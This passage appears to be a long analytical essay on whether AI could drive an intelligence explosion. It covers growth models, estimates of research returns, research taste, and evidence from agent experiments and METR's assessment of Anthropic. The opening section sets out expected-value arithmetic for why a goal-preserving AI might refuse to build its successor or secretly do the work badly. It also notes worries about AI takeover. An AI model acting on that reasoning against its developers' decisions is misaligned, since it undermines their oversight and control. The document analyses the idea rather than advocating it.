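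The decision depends on the odds. Let 1 be the value, by the present system's standards, of carrying on as it is. Suppose a successor with the same goals would achieve G times as much, a successor with different goals would achieve nothing of value, and the chance of preserving the goals is p. Then the system should build the successor only if

p × G > 1

If the successor would achieve three times as much as the current system, the system should build it only if the chance of preserving its goals is more than one in three. At a 20% chance, building has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 1 for not building, so the system should refuse. It should also consider later generations, since the successor will face the same choice. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing on its goals, the chance that they survive ten generations is only about 35%. A less rational system might ignore these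 risks and build the successor anyway, so more rationality could slow an intelligence explosion.

Salib's argument assumes that self-improvement puts a system's goals at risk. Training a new model from scratch plainly does, at least with present methods, but running the same model on faster chips, giving it better tools or making more copies of it does not. A cautious system could still gain a good deal of speed and effective labour in these ways. It might also find a way to secure a successor's goals, perhaps more easily than people could, because it could examine its own workings and experiment on copies of itself. The argument is strongest for the period after a system understands the risk and before anyone knows how to remove it.

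The example also assumes that refusing leaves the system in place. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro says that a system may accept changes to its goals if the alternative is worse, as when a defeated army agrees to terms that preserve some of what it fought for. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being replaced by a rival with different goals if it refuses, and that building the successor would prevent this. Refusing is then worth only 0.4, so building is the better choice at 0.6. Competition between AI developers makes this quite likely, because a system that declined to help with its successor would probably not stay in use for long.

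Salib's argument also assumes that the AI decides whether to train new models. At present, people decide, and AI systems help because their developers have trained them to follow instructions. If one refused, the developer could retrain it or use a different one. Refusal would seriously slow progress only if all the systems capable of the work refused or secretly did it badly. The worry doesn't apply to Drexler's services, because a service that tests new models has no long-term goals that the next model could undermine.

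## Where rationality enters models of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, whether people or AI systems decide to build the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce by getting both faster and better at AI research. These two changes affect the feedback loop differently, and a standard economic model can separate what AI systems would achieve through numbers and speed from what they would add by making better decisions.

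### The growth model and r

Most recent models of the loop adapt a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on weak links. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same AI system runs on half as much computing power. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The number c sets the overall pace. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52% instead of 100%, because some of them pursue the same ideas or get in each other's way. β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.75, the same researchers make progress 41% more slowly each time software doubles in efficiency.

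Suppose a laboratory with these values doubles its staff. Progress speeds up, then slows again as the easier ideas run out. It is back at its old rate when software has become 1.74 times as efficient as it was at the time of the hiring. In general this factor is 2^r, where

r = λ / β

So r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In this example, r is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

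While people do the research, more efficient software doesn't add to the workforce. But if AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in step with S, and the formula becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and the growth rate rises as software improves. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

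### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in a March 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. They focused on estimating r and argued that it could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems had fully automated AI research. They called the result a software intelligence explosion because it would come from better algorithms and data, without additional hardware.

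In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far the acceleration would go. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58%. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A "year of progress" here means what better software and more hardware together have recently achieved in a year. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

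Later estimates haven't settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below it. The data are also poor, since researchers have only very imperfect measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research.

Such errors can easily move an estimate across the threshold. Suppose software efficiency doubled six times while the number of published authors doubled four times. The estimate of r would be 6 / 4 = 1.5. But if research effort, including companies' unpublished work, had actually doubled eight times, the true value would be 6 / 8 = 0.75.

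### Copies, speed and judgement

So far E has been a single quantity. For AI researchers, it helps to divide it:

E = copies × speed × judgement

Judgement is a multiplier here, so a workforce with a judgement of 2 gets as much done as one with twice as many equally fast workers and a judgement of 1.

A laboratory can use the same gain in software efficiency to run more copies or faster ones, but not both. If its software doubled in efficiency, it could run 2,000 AI researchers instead of 1,000, or run the original 1,000 twice as fast. The extra speed is probably worth more than the extra researchers. Two researchers may duplicate each other's work, which one researcher working twice as fast would avoid, so the discount λ should apply less to speed than to numbers.

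In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that a model in which only efficiency grows is really a model of an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He treats such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that made them more intelligent.

The following example illustrates what improving judgement could add, but is not an estimate. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, as before, and software efficiency first doubles after six months if judgement stays at its original level.

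If only copies and speed increase, the growth rate is proportional to S^(0.6 − 0.75), or S^(−0.15), so progress slows as S increases. If the laboratory starts with judgement twice as good and it stays at that level, the growth rate is 52% higher at every value of S, but the exponent is still −0.15.

Now suppose that judgement improves along with the software, rising as S^0.5, or by 41% for each doubling of efficiency. Effort then rises as S^1.5. The exponent is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.75 = +0.15, so progress accelerates.

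| Judgement | Exponent | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its original level | −0.15 | 6.0 months | 15.3 months | 100 months |
| Twice as good, then stays there | −0.15 | 4.0 months | 10.1 months | 66 months |
| Rises as S^0.5 | +0.15 | 5.4 months | 2.1 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the last row, S would become infinite after about 55 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

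By the same arithmetic, a laboratory that always spent half its research effort on a fashionable approach that didn't work would progress 34% more slowly. Its r would not change, so irrationality of this kind would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

Steadily worsening decisions could prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose β is only 0.5. Then r is 1.2 and the exponent is +0.1, so copies alone are enough for acceleration. If judgement deteriorated by 13% with each doubling, perhaps because AI managers chose badly among a growing number of proposals, the exponent would fall to about −0.02 and growth would slow.

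In this model, an intelligence explosion therefore requires judgement to improve only if r, as measured from copies and speed, is 1 or less. If r is above 1, researchers whose judgement stayed at the level of a competent human's would be enough, provided that experiments kept pace with them.

It is uncertain whether judgement would improve along with efficiency. More efficient training lets a developer train a better model on the same hardware, and a better model may choose better experiments. But Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. The choice of a research direction can only partly be checked. An experiment eventually gives a measurable result, but a promising direction can take months to succeed and may fail for reasons unrelated to how well it was chosen.

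### When computing power for experiments is scarce

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Let L be labour (copies times speed) and K the computing power available for experiments. If neither can easily replace the other, a simple formula for research effort is

1/E = ½/L + ½/K

When L and K are both 1, E is 1. With K still at 1, a hundred times as much labour raises E only to 1.98, and infinite labour would raise it only to 2, because the additional researchers would mostly be waiting to use the machines.

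Better judgement can help where more labour can't, because it increases what the laboratory learns from each experiment. If judgement multiplies the whole of E, doubling judgement raises E from 1 to 2, which is slightly more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in labour.

Researchers have begun to measure judgement in these terms. *TasteVal* (2026) tests experimental taste, meaning skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Each model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, programs and runs them. A model's score, or multiplier, is the computing power human experts need to reach a given result, divided by the computing power the model needs. If the experts need 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

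Scarce computing power also makes acceleration harder. When labour is so plentiful that more of it no longer helps, effort rises only as fast as judgement does. In the worked case, judgement that rises as S^0.5 gives an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.45, so progress slows sharply. Acceleration would require judgement to rise faster than S^1.25, or by more than 138% with each doubling of efficiency, whereas a modest improvement was enough when experiments were plentiful.

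Compute might become less scarce as software improves, because more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. If the same saving applied to every experiment, a laboratory could run about 1% more of them on its existing hardware. Such savings help less if new ideas have to be tested on models as large as the best current ones, since those models keep growing. A laboratory might then do better to look for research directions that need fewer large experiments, which takes judgement.

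### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The forecasting group AI Futures Project expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better judgement in research, which it calls research taste, and puts this judgement at the centre of its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) contrasts this approach with Davidson and Houlden's, which relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance.

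The model has three stages. In the first, AI systems take over all of a leading AI company's programming, which lets the company run experiments faster. In the second, they match the research taste of the company's best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, they improve themselves beyond that level. Faster programming matters less as computing power becomes the main constraint, so the fastest scenarios depend on research taste.

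Usually these scenarios involve what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which progress would accelerate through better taste alone, without better programming or more computing power. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. With fixed hardware, effective compute doubles whenever S does. The growth rate of S then changes in proportion to

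S^(m − β)

and progress accelerates when m is greater than β. This condition has no λ, because taste multiplies progress directly. If β were 0.75, taste would have to improve by more than 68% with each doubling of software efficiency.

As of December 2025, the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 38% chance that m was greater than β. Simulations without a taste-only singularity could still produce superintelligence quickly. The model counts a system as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrived five years after programming was fully automated.

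Lifland expects a faster transition than his model predicts. The model gave a 26% chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy, and because laboratories could shift to research that needs less computing power.

These numbers depend on assumptions about taste that nobody has tested beyond the human range. Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much out of each experiment as the median one. If equal steps in ability always multiply results by the same factor, a system ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best will get 16 times as much as the best researcher. A survey with 12 responses suggested that something like this holds among human researchers. It can't show whether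 better taste keeps multiplying results by the same factor far above the human range, where the best possible choice of experiment might be only slightly better than a good one.

The model's structure matters as much as its parameter values. The group's December model puts the expected date of full programming automation three to five years later than its earlier model did, mainly because it better represents how AI speeds up research. That improvement changed the forecast more than the new data did.

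### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked more generally what a system gains by reinvesting its intelligence in larger or faster computers and better algorithms, which produce more intelligence to reinvest. He did not settle on a formula, but he illustrated the process with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942.

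The important number there was k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. When another pull raised k to 1.0006, the level began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses k to compare three positions on AI.

- With k well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so reinvestment soon stops helping. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their logarithm in base 2, the gain is 9.97 units. Reinvesting it raises the total gain only to 9.98.
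- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI systems gradually take over a larger share of the world's intellectual work, and the economy grows exponentially at a rising rate. No single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky associates this view with Robin Hanson.
- With k far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion, in which one system improves itself rapidly before it needs new chip factories.

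His main argument for the third, which he also used in his debate with Hanson, is that human brains stayed the same while technology improved, whereas an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own thinking. He also argues that large gains in intelligence needn't become exponentially harder, because evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. Evolution also worked on brains and bodies by methods very different from AI research, so its pace is weak evidence about β for software.

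In his account, rationality matters because it affects how a system responds to obstacles. A heap of uranium bricks can't push an absorbing rod back out, but a rational agency that meets an obstacle will look for a way around it. If it lacks computing power for experiments, it may redesign them, buy more hardware or work on a different problem. In the growth model, λ and β are fixed numbers that describe how research has gone so far. A highly rational research system might raise λ by coordinating its copies well, or lower β by finding new fields where good ideas are still easy to come by. Estimates of r based on past data from human laboratories would then be too low, though we can't tell from those data by how much.

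### Generation time

The Chicago experiment also shows that k alone doesn't determine speed. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and these slowed the whole reaction. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

Ord thinks that models of intelligence explosions have neglected the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop, which he calls its generation time. For AI research, this could be the time needed to design, train and deploy a new model. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a discovery instantly made the researchers better.

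This simplification affects what the equations predict. If the growth rate is c × S^(λ − β) and λ is larger than β, S rises towards a vertical asymptote, a date before which it exceeds every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth. (He also uses the letter r, but for the quantity 1 + λ − β, so his condition r > 1 is the same as Eth and Davidson's even though the two numbers differ.)

With discrete generations, an asymptote is impossible unless the generation time falls towards zero. If every generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, and each brings a finite improvement. Capability might double in the first generation, rise fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third, but it would still be finite after ten years.

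Even shrinking generation times may not produce singular growth, in which improvement becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose successive generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The first hundred take about 5.2 years and the first million about 14.4, but the total rises without limit, so infinitely many generations never fit into a finite period. They do fit if each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers discusses. Ord proves that singular growth requires exactly two things, a finite sum of generation times and an infinite sum of improvements, so larger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

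He concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. For example, capability might grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be finite at every date, but an economist using the standard equation could mistake the pattern for a sign of an approaching asymptote.

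Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. A laboratory may redesign the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the slower ones don't keep up.

Suppose each generation is 20% better than the last, and automation cuts the generation time from six months to one month. The system then improves by a factor of almost 9 each year, up from 1.44. Growth is faster than exponential while the generation time is falling. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential at the new rate, and it eventually levels off as the system approaches some limit.

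Forecasters sometimes assume that this limit is the best possible intelligence, and then predict the resulting system's behaviour as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. Ord objects that an explosion could end far below that level. The best possible neural network may be much worse than some other design, and the available training data may lack information that certain skills require. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a system that is much better than people at AI research but still inconsistent elsewhere, unlike Omohundro's ideal agent.

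Progress could still be fast or dangerous without an asymptote. If AI research went ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Thorstad's objections

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth can accelerate for long enough to make this happen. To show how much the hypothesis assumes, he cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18 months.

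He argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often ends. A 1960 paper fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. Defenders of growth models don't claim that anything will become infinite, and Ord argues that a model is useful if it fits well over a large range of capabilities, even if it breaks down afterwards. The population example still shows that a curve can fit decades of data and then fail, and data on AI research cover a much shorter period.

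Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He adds that the subject of the research causes the problem, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI systems won't remove it.

The growth model already includes falling research productivity as β, and productivity can fall even when r is high. In another of Thorstad's own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Output therefore doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which puts r at roughly 5. Chip research also needed expensive factories, and software may behave differently. But falling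 productivity stops acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in researchers.

Thorstad has a stronger case about growth over many orders of magnitude. The standard model assumes that β stays the same however far software improves, and Ord agrees that this assumption comes from using a simple formula rather than from findings about research. If β rises as software approaches its limits, r will eventually fall below 1. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

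He also objects that one step that resists improvement can hold up the whole loop, and that better hardware requires mines, factories and energy. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays the same, so slow factories don't delay it directly. But fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, and this bottleneck makes acceleration depend heavily on judgement.

His fifth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

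Ord replies in his paper that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units. Performance in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

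Research output is the relevant measure for the growth model. More copies of the same AI system do more research without being any more intelligent, so Thorstad's last objection has little force against a labour explosion. It is more serious for forecasts that depend on taste. If taste rose only by equal steps with each doubling of efficiency, say from 1 to 1.4 to 1.8 to 2.2, its percentage gains would shrink, and it would eventually fall behind the growth implied by any fixed value of β.

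Thorstad finds a related gap in Chalmers's case for the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, arguing that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much less capable of designing a computer. A system's general intelligence, or its consistency with the axioms of expected utility, is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the judgement that the growth model requires.

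## What the evidence on AI-driven research shows

AI agents can already do much of the engineering in AI research, so whether they can choose what to work on now matters a lot. When researchers tested this on real research questions, the agents chose badly. People still direct the research at Anthropic, but its models seem to be improving about twice as fast as a year ago, probably mostly because its staff use AI.

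### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

In most earlier tests, an agent tried to improve a score that a program can check, which leaves out the decision about what to study. In others, AI-written papers went to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider such reviews unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in.

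One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it was trained on. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may make poor predictions at a hospital with older patients.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use a computer for days at a time. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. It could start helper agents and ask AI reviewing tools for criticism. The agents had five days, but when they submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer still rated "Weak Reject", the researchers gave them a sixth.

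The authors of the original papers gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents did much of the work well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents also reported their failures honestly. Five times, a helper agent misreported or invented a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

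The agents had trouble deciding what to do with the ideas. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to try three methods. It quickly tested one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then changed its goal and argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. It spent nearly all of the remaining time before the original deadline, about 110 hours, refining this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

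Suppose two of the six approaches would have worked, and each small experiment had a 40% chance of detecting an approach that works. Both would fail their tests 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the agent would then wrongly conclude that nothing works.

Criticism didn't improve the agents' papers much. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer the researchers set up never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, it called the personality traits that the agent studied "the friendliest possible case", and the expert on personas later complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked them. But the agents gave such objections about as much weight as minor ones, and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the one reviewing tool that liked their early drafts.

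### Which failures were failures of judgement

Kirgis and colleagues identify five problems: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and a tendency to drift from instructions.

Failing to abandon a dead end is also a failure of judgement. The agents had the information they needed to see that their projects were failing, and they could have started again by creating helpers with no memory of the earlier attempts, but they rarely did. Ignoring instructions is a different kind of problem. Both agents exceeded the nine-page limit, apparently because the model lost track of its rules as the record of its work grew. Better memory might fix that without improving the agents' research decisions.

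The waste of resources is harder to classify. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people but work much faster. The researchers disagree about why the agents' responses were uncreative. Some think the agents ran out of ideas, and others think they were too attached to their early conclusions to look for new ones.

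Avoiding any of these mistakes would not have required superhuman judgement. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher might have backtracked much earlier, while there was still time to try something else.

They repeated the question about tables of data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own Codex software, to check that OpenClaw hadn't caused the problems. This agent had the opposite problem with money and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the budget moving from one hypothesis to another and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It did find a real dataset containing the kind of change it was studying, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise, it made many of the same mistakes.

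Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that produced an acceptable paper three times in ten would fail on both 49% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. The original authors had taken months and used far more computing power, though the agents didn't use all the computing power available to them.

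The team includes Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team has published the reviews, and other experts can check the evidence on the personas question.

The specific mistakes are more informative than the two rejections, because similar ones appeared in trial runs and with a different company's model. But at least some of the weakness shrinks as models think for longer, since trial runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning produced much worse papers. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on the questions because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and both companies have since built more capable models.

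Some evidence suggests that AI models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project, and gentic.news' *Anthropic*, an AI-written news report, gives scores of 51% for November 2025 and 64% for April 2026. But choosing a good next step is narrower than noticing that a whole project should stop, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were much worse at noticing when to stop.

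### How much faster Anthropic is moving

A laboratory can benefit from AI long before it can leave a project to an agent. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

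Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work led by agents could also rise without a matching rise in progress. If cheap agents let a company run hundreds of minor experiments that it would otherwise have skipped, that share would rise even if the important projects went no faster.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed researchers there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In November, they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

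According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index combines results from many tests, and the data included several models that Anthropic hadn't released. Considering other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

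METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI, a number METR calls very uncertain. For example, if the speed of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it.

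The comparison also depends on the starting point, and METR notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in work like the two NeurIPS questions. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and says that the index has sometimes understated how much models improve in practical use.

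Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that removing it makes METR's work harder to check, but says that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would help other companies go faster.

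Even researchers who saw the evidence had trouble interpreting it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR's report is still much better evidence than a company's unsupported claim, because METR had unusual access, takes no payment for its evaluations and was free to publish its overall conclusions, including one unwelcome to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated how fast progress was accelerating.

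Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised a previous survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

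There is good reason to distrust such estimates, since METR has found that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In an experiment in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later experiment, programmers who had also taken part in the first were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were also compatible with no effect. The true gains may have been larger, since the later experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefited most.

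The staff could also be right about their own work without the company moving 12 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's report, estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering would make overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. Even considering labour alone, staff who did half of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at their usual speed would finish it all only 1.85 times as fast.

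The remaining half often involves checking and deciding. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The doubling therefore comes from combining fast AI labour with human judgement, and we can't tell from it how well the AI would do without that judgement.

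### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Doubling the speed of research isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because a single increase in research effort speeds up progress only until the easier ideas run out, as with the laboratory that doubled its staff in the earlier example. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also stressed that ideas become harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI has to add enough to research to outweigh that growing difficulty.

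*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) expresses this condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

Suppose that AI systems that are 1% better raise research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next systems 0.4% better. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives 0.2, so a 10% improvement leads to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, and the total gain levels off at 12.5%. This product corresponds to k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, so the loop sustains itself only if the product is at least 1.

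Cunningham and colleagues found in a rough calculation that the loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam also estimates that the loop is too weak, and would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the example, a product of 0.2 would have to become five times as large to reach 1. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

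METR's report doesn't contradict either estimate, since a loop that can't sustain itself may still make progress much faster. With a product of 0.5, the rounds following a 10% improvement would eventually bring the total to 20%. Every improvement from outside the loop, such as a new generation of chips or another thousand researchers, would have twice the effect. But progress would fade if the outside improvements stopped. Tom Cunningham, the economics paper's lead author, also co-wrote METR's report two months later, so the two documents probably reflect much the same understanding of how the loop works.

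Still, METR's findings make it harder to assume that the loop will stay weak. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A year is also a short period from which to infer a trend. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump in capability, with progress otherwise as fast as before, could explain the models Anthropic has released. This explanation is much less plausible when the unreleased models are included.

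Several forecasters brought their predictions forward after reading the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes new estimates from the AI Futures Project and from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

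A single figure for speed also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. A feedback loop could strengthen for narrow abilities while models improved little at anything else. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out.

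### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that narrow progress would be enough to start with. In a 13 November essay, he says that AI systems as good as the best people at AI research may be only a couple of years away, or possibly only months (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

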